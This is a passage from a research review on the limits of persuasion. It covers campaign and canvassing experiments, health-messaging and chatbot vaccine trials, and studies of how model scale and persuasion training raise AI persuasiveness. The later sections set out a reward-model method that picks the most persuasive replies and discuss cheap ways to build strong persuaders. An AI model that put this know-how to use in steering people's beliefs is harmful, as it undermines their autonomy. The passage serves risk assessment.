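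In one experiment, participants read a 1,000-word newspaper article in which the Republican senator Rand Paul argued for a flat income tax. Among participants recruited online, the article raised support on a seven-point scale by 1.13 points for Republicans and 0.54 for Democrats. Among people who worked in and around policymaking in Washington, the increases were 0.52 and 0.29. Coppock regards the two parties' responses as similar, although Republicans moved about twice as far. Democrats also moved toward Paul's position, which matters more for a theory of resistance than how far they moved. If people twisted unwelcome arguments to defend what they already believed, Democrats should have moved away from his position or stayed where they were.

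So a person can dislike a message and still disagree after reading it, but have moved a little towards its position. Coppock excludes messages about which side a group supports, such as the news that Republicans in Congress back a bill. Such messages can push members of opposing parties in opposite directions.

These shifts also last longer than those in general election campaigns. *The Long-lasting Effects of Newspaper Op-Eds on Public Opinion* (Coppock, Ekins and Kirby, 2018) tested five articles, including Paul's, and found average shifts of about half a point on the seven-point scale that lasted at least a month.

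### Conversations on the doorstep

Deep canvassing, unlike an article or advertisement, is a two-way conversation. The canvasser asks for the voter's views without judging them, and the two exchange personal stories connected with the issue. Broockman and Kalla (2016), in *Durably reducing transphobia*, tested this in Miami, where activists feared a campaign against a law protecting transgender people from discrimination. Of the 501 voters who came to the door, some had a conversation of about ten minutes in which canvassers asked them to recall a time when others had judged them for being different. The rest talked with canvassers about recycling.

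The conversations made voters' feelings towards transgender people about 10 points warmer on a 100-point scale. For comparison, Americans' feelings towards gay men and lesbians warmed by 8.5 points between 1998 and 2012. The voters remained more accepting three months later.

Support for the law did not differ between the groups in the first two follow-up surveys, perhaps because many people in the comparison group did not know what "transgender" meant. Six weeks after the visits, the researchers added a definition to the question, and the treated group was 0.36 points more supportive on a seven-point scale. The researchers then showed everyone an advertisement attacking such laws. Support fell in both groups, but the gap between them remained. By three months, the effect of the advertisement had worn off, and the treated group was still 0.30 points more supportive.

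Kalla and Broockman (2019), in *Reducing exclusionary attitudes through interpersonal conversation*, followed this with three larger experiments involving 6,869 voters. The effects again lasted for months but were smaller. In the experiment on attitudes to unauthorised immigrants, the full conversation shifted opinions by 0.08 SD, or 2 points on a 100-point scale with an SD of 25. That figure includes people who opened the door but declined to talk, and the estimate for those who did talk was 0.12 SD. For telephone conversations about transgender people, the corresponding estimates were 0.04 and 0.08 SD.

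Some voters in the immigration experiment had a shorter conversation, in which canvassers made the same arguments without exchanging stories. This shorter conversation had no detectable effect. The full conversation lasted 11 minutes on average and the short one five, so the extra time might explain the difference. Kalla and Broockman doubt this, because in their next experiment a longer version worked no better than a shorter one. In that experiment, stories told by other people on video worked as well as stories that canvassers and voters told each other. The stories therefore don't have to come from the people in the conversation, which matters for an AI that has no life story of its own.

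The failure of the canvassers' arguments is harder to reconcile with the AI experiments, where models persuaded people mainly by arguing. Timing may explain part of the difference, because the AI studies measured attitudes within minutes, while the first canvassing survey began four days after the visit. Coppock finds that effects typically shrink to between a third and a half of their original size within ten days. If the canvassers' arguments had moved people by 0.1 SD at the door, only 0.03 to 0.05 SD might have been left by then, and the experiment could easily have missed an effect that small. The canvassers also had a few prepared points about a group that many voters already disliked, whereas a model can try another argument when one fails.

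### AI conversations about candidates

In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, published in *Nature*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) tested AI persuasion in the kind of contest where campaigns have the least effect. They randomly assigned voters in three countries to talk with a model that argued for one of the two leading candidates. In the United States, about two months before the 2024 presidential election, a model arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. A model arguing for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. In Canada and Poland, before national elections in 2025, the models moved opposing voters by about 10 points.

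Lin and colleagues estimate that the pro-Harris model had roughly four times the effect of video advertisements in the 2016 and 2020 presidential elections. Based on figures from Hewitt and colleagues, an exceptionally good advertisement might achieve an effect of 1.4 points. The pro-Harris model's effect was well above that, while the pro-Trump model's was no larger. The comparison is rough because the AI figures cover only people who supported the opposing candidate, while the advertising figures cover everyone who watched.

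The US conversations took place at about the same stage of the campaign as the earlier field experiments in which persuasion worked at first but faded before the vote. The 3.9-point shift in early September may therefore have disappeared by November.

### From small effects to a ceiling

Small campaign effects suggest a limit on how far people can be persuaded only if better persuaders achieve no more. Campaign research offers several other explanations for small effects, and some of them would not apply to conversational AI.

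One possible explanation for these small effects is that the messages are too short. A 30-second advertisement has time for one or two claims, while a conversation with a model can go on for as long as the person wants. The larger effects of opinion articles and AI conversations fit this explanation. But Kalla and Broockman's canvassers talked with voters about the issue each voter cared about most and still changed almost no votes. So replacing a video with a conversation is not enough by itself, at least when the persuader follows a script.

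Inattention explains less of campaigns' small effects than one might expect. Voters throw away leaflets and ignore television, but when Coppock, Hill and Vavreck showed people a campaign advertisement, more than nine in ten remembered seeing one, and the effects were still tiny. People replying to a chatbot are certainly paying attention, but those who ignore leaflets may never start a conversation with one.

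Polls might also stay still because rival campaigns win over equal numbers of voters. Kalla and Broockman point out that this can't explain the experimental results, because a rival doesn't know who is in the treatment group and so can't aim its replies at those people. An excess of earlier visits doesn't explain the results either, since the great majority of voters had received no other persuasive visit.

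But opposing arguments can also weaken persuasion because someone who has already heard both sides is persuaded less by hearing one of them again. This remains true with AI, and if both parties use AI, voters will hear better arguments from each. In the experiments on conspiracy theories, a second AI more than reversed the first one's effect on average. Two very persuasive systems could therefore leave an election's result unchanged, even if each could change a voter's mind on its own.

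Coppock offers a broader reason to expect small effects. If messages moved people much further, he writes, opinions would swing wildly with every new advertisement. This is a good argument about everyday messages, but it hardly applies to rare and much longer exposures, which could move the few people who have them a long way without making public opinion unstable.

The last of these obstacles, what voters already know, is probably the hardest for an AI to overcome. The average effect in Hewitt's archive was smaller in the 2020 presidential race than in races for lower office that year, and AI moved Americans less than it moved Canadians or Poles. Trump was running for president for the third time in 2024, so nearly all American voters must already have had an opinion of him. Party loyalty may also be stronger in the United States, and the experiments can't separate these explanations because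 the three countries differ in many ways. A model can search for facts that a voter hasn't heard, as the Oregon group did by mail, but the voter will still know the candidate and see the party's name on the ballot.

### Attitudes to issues and choices between candidates

A vote combines many opinions, and a persuader usually works on only a few of them. The gap between issues and candidates may therefore have little to do with how stubborn people are. In a made-up example, a voter rates a candidate by averaging ten considerations, each scored from 0 to 100. An AI that raises one of them by 14 points, about its average effect on policy attitudes in the 2026 experiments, raises the candidate's rating by only 1.4 points.

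If this picture is right, a longer conversation that covered five of the ten considerations could move the rating by 7 points. The effect would be smaller if party matters far more than anything else, as Kalla and Broockman argue. Changing a person's vote is harder than changing their rating. A Trump supporter whose rating of Harris rises from 10 to 14 has moved by the average amount in the American experiment, but will still vote for Trump.

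Ballot measures and primaries lie between the two, because people cast a real vote but have no party label to guide them. Kalla and Broockman's review found clear effects of campaign contact in both. Lin and colleagues report large effects of AI on support for a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelics. Near-zero effects in general elections are a reasonable basis for forecasting how many votes an AI could change in the last weeks of a presidential race, but a poor one for forecasting how far it could change opinion on a referendum, a new technology or a foreign conflict, where most people have heard much less and no party has told them what to think.

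## What health communication research shows about how far people move

Health campaigns mostly ask people to do things that are good for them, such as walking more or getting a vaccine. If people resist persuasion mainly because they suspect speakers of wanting to exploit them, health messages should do fairly well. Researchers can also measure success better in health than in politics, because votes are secret, while pharmacies and national registers record who had which vaccine and when. A trial therefore doesn't have to rely on what people say they did.

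### Campaigns and the choice of message

Media campaigns for healthier habits have small average effects. *The effects of policy actions to improve population dietary patterns*, a review of nutrition policies, cites Snyder's analysis of 37 campaigns promoting fruit and vegetables. The average effect was a correlation (r) of 0.08, where 0 would mean the campaigns made no difference. If a campaign reached half of a town and half of the town ate well, an r of 0.08 would mean that 54% of the people reached ate well, compared with 46% of the rest.

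Such figures are less reliable than those from the political experiments, because researchers can rarely choose at random who sees a billboard. None of the nine studies in *Do mass media campaigns improve physical activity?* randomised people. *A Community-wide Media Campaign to Promote Walking in a Missouri Town* reports that people who had seen the campaign were 3 to 10 percentage points ahead of the others on healthy behaviours. But people who already like walking may be more likely to notice posters about it. Reach also varied, from 11% to 90% in the nine exercise studies, so the average effect on a whole population can be small even when a message strongly affects the few people who see it.

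*Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness* (O'Keefe and Hoeken, 2021) tested whether campaigners can do better by choosing their messages more carefully. It drew on 30 meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies. Each covered one choice a persuader makes, such as whether to tell a story. Together they included 1,149 experiments and 280,591 people. The median advantage of the better option was an r of about 0.10.

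| Choice | Experiments | Average advantage (r) | Likely range in a new experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stress gains rather than losses | 165 | 0.02 | −0.15 to 0.18 |
| Tell a story | 34 | 0.07 | −0.11 to 0.24 |
| Tailor the message to a culture | 67 | 0.07 | −0.22 to 0.36 |
| Use strong rather than weak arguments | 13 | 0.19 | −0.08 to 0.44 |
| Give more evidence | 31 | 0.23 | 0.04 to 0.40 |

The last column gives the prediction interval, the range in which the result of a similar new experiment would probably fall. For 28 of the 30 choices, this range included zero, so the option that is better on average will sometimes be worse. For example, stories persuade slightly more than other formats on average, but a campaigner who switches to a story could easily end up with less support.

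To test whether each technique works for the right audience, O'Keefe and Hoeken repeated the analysis for 93 single conditions, such as a particular medium, and 214 pairs of conditions. The median advantage was no larger (0.07 and 0.06), and nearly all the ranges still included zero. Hewitt and colleagues found political advertisements just as hard to predict.

O'Keefe and Hoeken warn against reading these results as a limit on persuasion. Their figures compare one message with another, so two messages that each moved people 20 points would show an advantage of zero. The figures do show a limit on how much a persuader can gain by presenting the same case differently. Giving more evidence seems to help more, since the amount of evidence was one of only two choices with a reliable advantage. The other, tested in only 14 small experiments, was a sales trick in which the speaker says something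 odd and then quickly gives a reason to agree.

### Reminders sent to millions of people

Wording also made little difference in the largest vaccination experiments, called megastudies because each one tests many messages at once on the same population. For *Megastudy shows that reminders boost vaccination but adding free rides does not*, Milkman, Ellis and colleagues (2024) worked with the US pharmacy chain CVS, which texted about 3.2 million customers in November 2022 to remind them of a new COVID-19 booster. Another 492,573 customers got no text.

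Pharmacy records showed that 5.09% of customers who were not sent a text got the booster within 30 days. The texts raised this by 1.05 percentage points on average, so they brought in about one in 90 of the people who would not otherwise have come. The most effective text, which suggested a day, a time and a pharmacy, added 1.20 points. The least effective, which offered facts about boosters and a pharmacist's phone number, added 0.95.

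Other megastudies found similar effects. In *A 680,000-person megastudy of nudges to encourage vaccination in pharmacies*, Milkman, Gandhi and colleagues report that texts to Walmart customers raised flu vaccination by an average of 2.0 percentage points over three months. All 22 texts worked better than sending no text, according to *A guide to megastudies*. In *Field testing the transferability of behavioural science knowledge on promoting vaccinations*, 13 of 14 texts clearly increased booster uptake, by 0.73 to 1.93 points from a base of 12.39%.

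The Walmart researchers found that the most effective text told people a vaccine was "waiting for you". Buttenheim, Milkman and colleagues (2022) tested similar wording on 11,188 patients in *Effects of Ownership Text Message Wording and Reminders*. A text saying that a flu shot was "reserved for you" worked better than no text, but it was not clearly better than one saying that shots were available. Most of the benefit seems to come from sending any reminder.

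These are excellent experiments, but they provide little evidence about how persuadable people are. A reminder isn't an argument, and everyone in the CVS study had already had their first course of COVID-19 vaccine, so many of them probably needed reminding rather than persuading. People who objected to vaccines would have been a much better test.

The CVS study also tested how well people can predict a message's effect. One version of the text offered a free taxi ride to the pharmacy and back. Milkman and colleagues asked 163 behavioural scientists to forecast how many people offered the ride would get vaccinated, and their median guess was 11.89%. Members of the public guessed 25.42%. About 6% actually did, no better than with the plain reminder. So expert intuition about how far a persuader could move people deserves little weight, whether the expert expects a low limit or no limit.

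### From intention to action

Most experiments on AI persuasion measure only what people think or say they will do. Health researchers have measured how much people's behaviour changes when their intentions do. Webb and Sheeran (2006), in *Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?*, combined 47 experiments in which a randomly assigned treatment had strengthened people's intentions. On average, intentions rose by 0.66 SD and behaviour changed by 0.36 SD, a little over half as much.

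Later meta-analyses give varying figures, which Conner and Norman (2025), in *Attitudes, Intentions and Behavior Change*, bring together.

| What the experiments changed | Size of that change | Change in behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Intentions, various behaviours (47 experiments) | 0.66 SD | 0.36 SD |
| Intentions to exercise (11) | 0.45 SD | 0.15 SD |
| Intentions to exercise or eat well (25) | 0.64 SD | 0.41 SD |
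| Attitudes, various behaviours (87) | 0.47 SD | 0.38 SD |

Using these ratios to convert changes in intentions or attitudes into changes in behaviour has two problems. First, the reviewers included only experiments in which the change in intentions or attitudes was statistically significant. This favours experiments that overestimated that change by chance, so behaviour may really change by a larger fraction of it than the ratios suggest. Second, Webb and Sheeran found another 15 experiments in which intentions changed by only 0.07 SD but behaviour still changed by 0.20 SD. Some of the 0.36 SD therefore probably came from something other than intentions, such as greater confidence.

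People fail to act on their intentions for several reasons. In one study that Conner and Norman describe, the correlation between intention and behaviour was 0.60 among people whose intentions stayed stable and 0.27 among those whose intentions wavered. The link is also weaker for difficult goals and for people in deprived circumstances, who may have less time and money to act on their intentions. A persuader could help keep someone's intentions stable by returning to the subject, but argument can't provide the time or money they lack.

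A Swedish trial, *Monetary incentives increase COVID-19 vaccinations* (Campos-Mercade, Meier and colleagues, 2021), compared people's intentions to get vaccinated with whether they did. The researchers surveyed 8,286 adults under 50 just as their age group became eligible for the vaccine, then checked the national vaccination register. In the control group, 83.2% said they would get vaccinated within 30 days and 71.6% did. That gap of nearly 12 points is larger than the effect of any intervention the researchers tested.

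One group had to write down the arguments that would best convince someone else to get vaccinated. This raised intentions by 2.7 percentage points and vaccinations by 1.3, though the increase in vaccinations could easily be due to chance. Another group was offered 200 kronor (about $24) to get vaccinated, which raised intentions by 3.7 points and vaccinations by 4.2. The money could give people a reason to go that month even if their opinion of the vaccine stayed the same.

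Milkman and colleagues note, however, that cash had no measurable effect on COVID-19 vaccination in American studies. The Swedish estimate for arguments is also too imprecise to rule out that the whole increase in intentions carried over into vaccinations. The Swedish trial shows that a small payment can raise vaccination more than a brief attempt at persuasion, but it didn't test a long, skilful conversation.

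### Chatbots against leaflets

The first chatbot trials on vaccines used scripted answers rather than language models. In 2021, Altay, Hugo Mercier and colleagues let French participants choose from a set of questions about COVID-19 vaccines and read prepared answers. Five minutes with the chatbot improved participants' attitudes toward the vaccines and their intentions to get vaccinated. They were younger and better educated than the French population, according to ENS, the Paris university behind the study, but Brand and Stafford (2022) replicated the effect among vaccine-hesitant people in the UK. This fits Mercier's view that people listen to good answers to their own objections.

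A language model can answer a reader's questions, so it ought to be more persuasive than a fixed text. Sehgal, Rai and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Brief Large Language Model–Based Chatbot Conversations and Parental Intentions for HPV Vaccination*, with 1,297 parents in the US, the UK and Canada. HPV is a virus that causes nearly all cervical cancer. All the parents had children who were old enough for the vaccine but, as far as the parents knew, hadn't had it. On average, they rated their chance of having their children vaccinated within a year at 27 out of 100.

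The researchers randomly assigned the parents to one of four groups. One group got no message, and another read a government leaflet of about 600 words. The other two talked with GPT-4o, which wrote in its usual style for one group and kept to three sentences at a time for the other. Parents had to read or chat for at least three minutes. Before each conversation, the researchers told the model the reason for not vaccinating that the parent had rated most important.

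| Group | Immediately | After 15 days | After 45 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government leaflet | +0.53 SD | Higher | +0.17 SD |
| GPT-4o, usual style | +0.48 SD | No clear effect | No clear effect |
| GPT-4o, short replies | +0.33 SD | Higher | No clear effect |

All the figures are for intention to vaccinate, compared with parents who got no message. The usual-style chatbot and the leaflet were about equally effective at first, each probably moving parents by around 12 points on the 100-point scale. The chatbot had each parent's main objection and could answer follow-up questions, but initially it was no more effective than a leaflet that was the same for every parent. This is a more direct test of tailoring than O'Keefe and Hoeken's average for cultural tailoring, and the result is just as discouraging.

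The leaflet was the only treatment with a clear effect after 45 days. This doesn't quite prove that its effect outlasted that of the chatbots, because Sehgal and colleagues compared each group with the parents who got no message, not the leaflet group with the chatbot groups, and almost a third of the parents had dropped out by then. But it doesn't support the idea that talking with an AI has a more lasting effect than reading.

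More parents also dropped out of the chatbot groups. Of the about 324 parents in each group, 39 in one chatbot group and 33 in the other started the survey but left before the main question, compared with 9 in the leaflet group. Roughly one in ten parents in the chatbot groups therefore dropped out, even though the conversation took only three minutes and they were being paid to take part.

No treatment clearly increased the number of parents who reported that their child had been vaccinated, but few children in any group got the vaccine (82 in total by day 45). By a rough calculation, a difference of less than about five percentage points between two groups would have looked like chance, so the trial could have missed an effect several times as large as that of a reminder text.

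AI did better in other comparisons. Sehgal and colleagues describe an American trial by Xu and colleagues in which a GPT-4 chatbot raised parents' intentions to vaccinate against HPV more than a government brochure did. But parents spent much longer with the chatbot, and they answered the final questions in the same session. The extra time may explain why this chatbot did better than the written material and the other only did as well. If so, conversation helped in these trials by getting people to take in more material, and a longer leaflet might have done the same if people read it.

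### A trial in Chinese schools

A larger trial in China measured vaccination itself. In *A vaccine chatbot intervention for parents to improve HPV vaccination uptake*, Hou, Wu and colleagues (2025) studied 2,671 parents of girls aged about 12 to 15 in Shanghai and Anhui province. They randomly assigned 180 whole school classes. For two weeks, half of the parents could use a chatbot built on GPT-4 that drew its answers from a database checked by public health experts. It could explain the vaccine's side effects and prices, where to get it and how to book. The other parents had only the usual local health promotion.

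| Outcome after two weeks | Chatbot | Usual promotion |
|---|---|---|
| Daughter vaccinated | 1.3% | 0.1% |
| Vaccination booked | 5.8% | 1.7% |
| Parent consulted a health professional | 49.1% | 17.6% |
| Parent willing to vaccinate (before → after) | 74.3% → 70.9% | 72.1% → 68.1% |

In the chatbot group, 7.1% of parents had vaccinated their daughter or booked an appointment, compared with 1.8% of the other parents. Hou and colleagues checked the vaccinations in official records but relied on parents' reports for the bookings, which accounted for most of the difference.

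The chatbot hardly changed parents' minds. Willingness fell slightly in both groups. The share of parents with high confidence in the vaccine rose by 5.1 points in the chatbot group and 2.5 points in the other, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Nearly three-quarters of the parents had been willing from the start but hadn't acted, and the chatbot seems to have helped some of them act. In the American, British and Canadian trial, by contrast, intentions rose but there was no detectable increase in vaccinations.

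The trial can't show how much of the effect came from the conversations, because it had no group that received reminders and a leaflet but no chatbot. The researchers sent parents a link to the chatbot every four days, and each link was also a reminder about the vaccine. Reminder texts alone added one or two points in most of the American megastudies, so the reminders might account for some of this trial's 5.3-point difference. The typical session lasted only about three minutes, although parents asked a median of 12 questions over the two weeks.

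The remaining obstacles were practical. Families had to pay for the vaccine themselves, at $48 to $183 a dose, and the version most of them preferred was so scarce that they often had to wait six months or more. Half of the parents in the chatbot group asked a health professional about the vaccine, but only about one in 14 booked or obtained a vaccination.

Sehgal and colleagues mention two more Chinese trials, in which chatbots increased vaccination against pneumococcal disease and self-testing for HIV. Those chatbots were partly or wholly scripted and operated within a health service. Chatbots that have changed behaviour have usually come with some practical help.

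### A ceiling, a weak message or an obstacle

The leaflet trial is the closest thing in this literature to evidence of a psychological ceiling, but it is weak evidence. The chatbot and the leaflet raised parents' intentions by almost the same amount, as one would expect if the parents couldn't be persuaded any further. But their average intention afterwards was only around 40 out of 100, which left plenty of room for a larger effect. A simpler explanation is that both spent three minutes giving parents much the same facts. The researchers used one model from 2024 without any special training in persuasion, and they didn't vary the length of the conversation. A stronger model or a longer conversation might have outperformed the leaflet, but that comparison has yet to be run.

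There is much better evidence for a limit on how far changing the message alone can move people. In more than a thousand experiments on message design, and in reminders sent to millions of people, the choice of wording mattered little. Giving people more information doesn't reliably work either. *Multilevel Targets for Promoting Pediatric HPV Vaccination* reviewed 34 studies of programmes aimed at parents, most of which tried to improve knowledge and attitudes. Vaccination rose in 16 of them, 6 had mixed results, and 12 found no improvement.

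Obstacles such as cost and effort explain much of the rest. Milkman and colleagues cite a 2010 study in which booking vaccination appointments for people by default raised uptake by 11.72 percentage points, about ten times as much as the average text message in their own trial. In another trial, described by Sehgal and colleagues, a chatbot made people more willing to take a stool test for bowel cancer but not to have a colonoscopy, which is more invasive and harder to arrange. Removing an obstacle helps only if it was what was stopping people. Free taxi rides did not increase vaccination among pharmacy customers who had already managed to get there for earlier doses.

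These obstacles limit behaviour in different ways. If people act on about half of any change in their intentions, a persuader that doubles its effect on intentions still doubles its effect on behaviour, so the gap between intention and behaviour reduces the effect of persuasion without capping it. A vaccine shortage sets a fixed limit, because once every dose has been used, better arguments can't increase the number of vaccinations. Most practical barriers fall between the two, since a very determined parent will find the money or wait six months.

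Small effects on health behaviour are therefore a poor guide to how far AI could change beliefs, because people can change their minds without taking a practical step such as booking an appointment. They are a better guide to how far an AI that only talks could change what people do. An assistant that could also find a clinic with the vaccine in stock and book the appointment might change behaviour far more, even without changing anyone's beliefs.

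## Whether larger models and persuasion training keep adding persuasive power

The chatbot that did no better than a leaflet in the HPV vaccine trial was GPT-4o with no special training in persuasion. A developer could try to make a more persuasive chatbot by building a larger model or by training an existing one to persuade. Experiments on tens of thousands of people have tested both, and so far training has produced larger gains.

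### Models that write a single message

The first large test of model size used static messages, which people read without replying. *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) compared 24 models. The smallest had 70 million parameters (the internal values that training adjusts), and the largest probably had at least 300 billion. Each model wrote arguments of about 200 words on ten American policy issues, such as abolishing the electoral college. In April and May 2024, 25,982 Americans each gave their opinion on one issue, most after reading one of the 720 AI messages.

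A model of average size moved readers by 5.8 points. Larger models were more persuasive, but the gains from added size soon shrank. Qwen1.5-7B, with seven billion parameters, was about as persuasive as GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, two leading models of the time that were probably at least 40 times its size.

The expected gain from larger models depends on the curve fitted to these results. If every tenfold increase in parameters adds the same amount, a model 100 times as large as the biggest in the experiment would gain 5.8 points. A curve that levels off fitted the data somewhat better, and on that curve the gain would be only 1.25 points.

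Small models may have been less persuasive because their messages were less likely to be coherent, keep to the issue and argue for the right side. The researchers scored each message on these criteria, and once they adjusted for the scores, size no longer clearly predicted persuasiveness. The leading models already had perfect scores, so making them larger couldn't make them more persuasive in this way. But the researchers did not plan this analysis in advance, and something else that comes with size could explain the result.

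An earlier version of the study, *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion* (2024), put the ceiling for such messages at about 12 points and noted that models trained to persuade might exceed it. AI has since passed 12 points in conversation. The experiment is now mainly of historical interest because its models are old and weren't trained to persuade, and readers couldn't reply to them.

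### Models that hold a conversation

The 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues examined whether larger models and persuasion training make AI more persuasive in conversations. Its three experiments ran in the UK from December 2024 to May 2025. The reported 76,977 participants are survey responses from 42,357 people, many of whom took part more than once. The first experiment compared models of different sizes, the second tested persuasion training, and the third tested newer commercial models with and without it. The first conversations covered ten issues, and later ones brought the total to 707.

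Conversation persuaded people more than a single message did. A 200-word message from GPT-4o moved people by 6.1 points, and conversation added another 2.9. For GPT-4.5, a larger model, the message moved people by 6.9 points and conversation added 3.6.

This time the researchers measured scale by training compute, the total number of calculations in a model's main training. The largest of the 17 models compared had about 64,000 times as much compute as the smallest. The figures for commercial models are estimates by outsiders, because the developers keep such details secret.

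Companies also train their models further after the main stage, and each does this post-training differently. To isolate the effect of scale, Hackenburg and colleagues trained ten open models, which anyone can download and modify, on the same 100,000 ordinary conversations.

| Models compared | Gain per tenfold increase in compute | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All 17 models | 1.59 points | 1.07 to 2.13 |
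| Ten open models with identical post-training | 1.83 points | 1.42 to 2.25 |
| Models with their developers' own post-training | 0.32 points | −1.18 to 1.85 |

When models had identical post-training, larger ones were clearly more persuasive. The smallest open model moved people by 1.2 points and the largest by 8.7. Among models with their developers' own post-training, persuasiveness showed no reliable trend with size, as the third experiment illustrates.

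| Model | Estimated compute, relative to GPT-4o | Persuasive effect |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, August 2024 version | 1 | 8.6 points |
| GPT-4o, March 2025 version | 1 | 11.8 points |
| GPT-4.5 | 5.5 | 10.5 points |
| Grok-3 | 12 | 9.1 points |

This doesn't show that scale has stopped mattering for the most advanced models. The comparison included only a few of them, and the interval is wide enough to contain the overall figure of 1.59. Differences in post-training could easily hide a trend of that size. In the same study, Qwen1.5-72B moved people by 6.3 points with the researchers' standard post-training and by 8.7 points with its developer's. Models with similar training compute can also differ widely in how well they reason or follow instructions, according to *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026).

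### Ten more points from scale alone

The line that Hackenburg and colleagues fitted to all the models has a simple form:

persuasive effect = a constant + 1.59 × log₁₀(compute)

Each tenfold increase in compute adds 1 to the logarithm, and so 1.59 points to the effect. Doubling compute adds about half a point.

On this line, the leading models of early 2025 moved people by 10.6 points. Adding another 10 points through scale alone would take about 6.3 tenfold increases in compute (10 ÷ 1.59), or roughly two million times as much. This estimate is very sensitive to the slope, which is uncertain. The multiple ranges from 50,000 at the top of the slope's interval to over two billion at the bottom.

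Developers have increased training compute quickly. By the study's estimates, OpenAI used about 80 times as much to train GPT-4.5 as it had for GPT-3.5, which came out more than two years earlier. At that pace, a two-million-fold increase would take about seven years, but the cost would become prohibitive long before then. If a training run costs $100 million today, one with two million times the compute would cost $200 trillion at the same prices, more than the world economy produces in a year. Even if computing became 100 times cheaper, it would still cost $2 trillion.

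A tenfold or hundredfold increase is much easier to imagine, and on the same trend line it would add 1.6 or 3.2 points.

The straight line may also overstate the gains of the largest models. Among the ten identically trained models, a flexible curve predicted the results slightly better, though not significantly. In Meta's Llama family, going from 8 billion to 70 billion parameters took about nine times the compute and added 2.7 points, while going from 70 billion to 405 billion took about six times the compute and added less than 1 point. The margins of error are too wide to tell whether returns really fell, but anyone who forecasts from the straight line is assuming that they didn't.

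### Newer models

Models have improved since these experiments, and some of that improvement has made them more persuasive. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested four newer models on 12,988 people in August 2025. The models argued either that unauthorised immigrants should be eligible for in-state college tuition or that the US should not raise its minimum wage to $15 an hour. The figures below show how many more people per hundred took the model's side.

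| Persuader | Tuition | Minimum wage |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.4 | 15.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 20.9 | 14.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 19.0 | 11.7 |
| Grok 4 | 18.8 | 12.7 |
| Short video by a human advocate | 13.5 | 5.9 |

The minimum-wage figure for the video comes from an earlier experiment, and Chen and colleagues adjusted that figure for differences between the two groups of participants. These numbers look larger than those in the 2025 study partly because they are based on counting people rather than points on a scale.

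Chen and colleagues conclude that recent gains in general ability have made models substantially more persuasive, but their own rankings fit this conclusion poorly. Grok 4 scored about twice as high as OpenAI's earlier o3 on a very hard academic exam, yet it was the least persuasive model overall. A second experiment that November included newer models from three of the four companies, and Claude models came first and Grok last.

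The better evidence for progress is that an earlier study by the same group, using Claude 3.5, found no clear difference in persuasiveness between AI and campaign advertisements. Costello's experiments on conspiracy theories also suggest progress, with larger shifts from the models of 2026 than from GPT-4o. Both comparisons are between separate experiments, and neither can distinguish the effect of scale from that of post-training. But they make it unlikely that persuasiveness had levelled off with the models of early 2025.

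### Choosing the most persuasive reply

Hackenburg and colleagues also tried to make models more persuasive without making them larger. Their most successful method used a reward model, a second AI that predicts how persuasive a reply will be. It worked as follows:

1. The researchers collected 56,283 conversations from their first experiment, along with each person's rating of the issue before and after.
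2. They cut each conversation into partial ones, containing the first turn, the first two turns, and so on.
3. They trained a copy of GPT-4o to read a partial conversation and predict how persuasive the whole conversation would turn out to be. To stop it from merely memorising examples, they also trained it to predict other things, such as the person's next reply.
4. In new conversations, the persuading model wrote 12 possible replies at each turn (20 in the third experiment). The reward model scored them all, and the participant saw only the one with the highest score.

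| Model | Without the reward model | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.9 points | 9.0 points |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 7.6 points | 9.8 points |
| GPT-4o, August 2024 version | 8.6 points | 8.9 points |
| Grok-3 | 9.1 points | 9.7 points |
| GPT-4.5 | 10.5 points | 11.8 points |
| GPT-4o, March 2025 version | 11.8 points | 12.7 points |

The Llama results come from the second experiment and the others from the third. On average, the reward model added 2.32 points for the open models. For the commercial models, it added 0.63 points across both experiments, with no gain in the second experiment.

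The small Llama model with the reward model was more persuasive than the large one without it, despite being trained with about a fiftieth of the compute. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that people with few resources could build powerful persuaders in this way. This is somewhat less alarming than it sounds, because the reward model that chose between the small model's replies was a version of GPT-4o, a much larger model.

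The method also has diminishing returns. Suppose the persuasiveness of the possible replies follows a bell curve and the reward model always picks the best. The best of 12 replies is then about 1.6 SD above the average reply, the best of 20 about 1.9 SD, and the best of 1,000 only about 3.2 SD. The gain is smaller in practice because a real reward model makes mistakes. It is also smaller when the replies are much alike, which is the researchers' tentative explanation for the small effect on commercial models.

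Choosing between replies doesn't change the model that writes them, so training that changes the model might add more persuasive power. The researchers tried this with supervised fine-tuning. They selected about 9,000 conversations in which people had been persuaded more than expected, given their starting opinions and backgrounds, and trained the Llama models to imitate those conversations. This added just 0.26 points, which could have been chance. One likely reason is that a conversation can succeed because the person was ready to change their mind, even if the AI's argument was mediocre, and a model learns little from copying such an argument.

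The largest gain came from a change to GPT-4o whose details only OpenAI knows. Across all conditions in the third experiment, the March 2025 version was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version. Based on the straight-line fit, getting the same gain from scale would take about 160 times as much compute. OpenAI may not have been trying to make the model more persuasive.

If people had been close to a psychological ceiling at 8 or 9 points, better post-training couldn't have moved them to 12, so the limit at that point was probably in the models. The researchers also estimated the effect of combining the best model, instructions, training and personal information. They used a statistical model to predict which 500 conversations would be most persuasive, and found an average effect of 15.9 points in those conversations, compared with 9.4 points in all conversations. Among people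 who had started out opposed, the effect was 26.1 points.

Persuasion training has no equivalent of the scaling line. The study used one set of 56,283 conversations to train its reward model and did not compare reward models trained on different amounts of data, so it can't show whether ten times as much would add another 2 points or almost nothing. The 3.5-point gain is even harder to extrapolate, since it comes from a single pair of models. Hackenburg and colleagues expect that their method could do better. Each of their models followed one assigned strategy, such as telling stories or citing facts, and the reward model could only choose between replies written under that strategy.

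### Personal information

Many people worry that AI will become more persuasive by learning about the people it talks to. Political campaigns already do a version of this, called microtargeting, by sending different messages to different kinds of voter.

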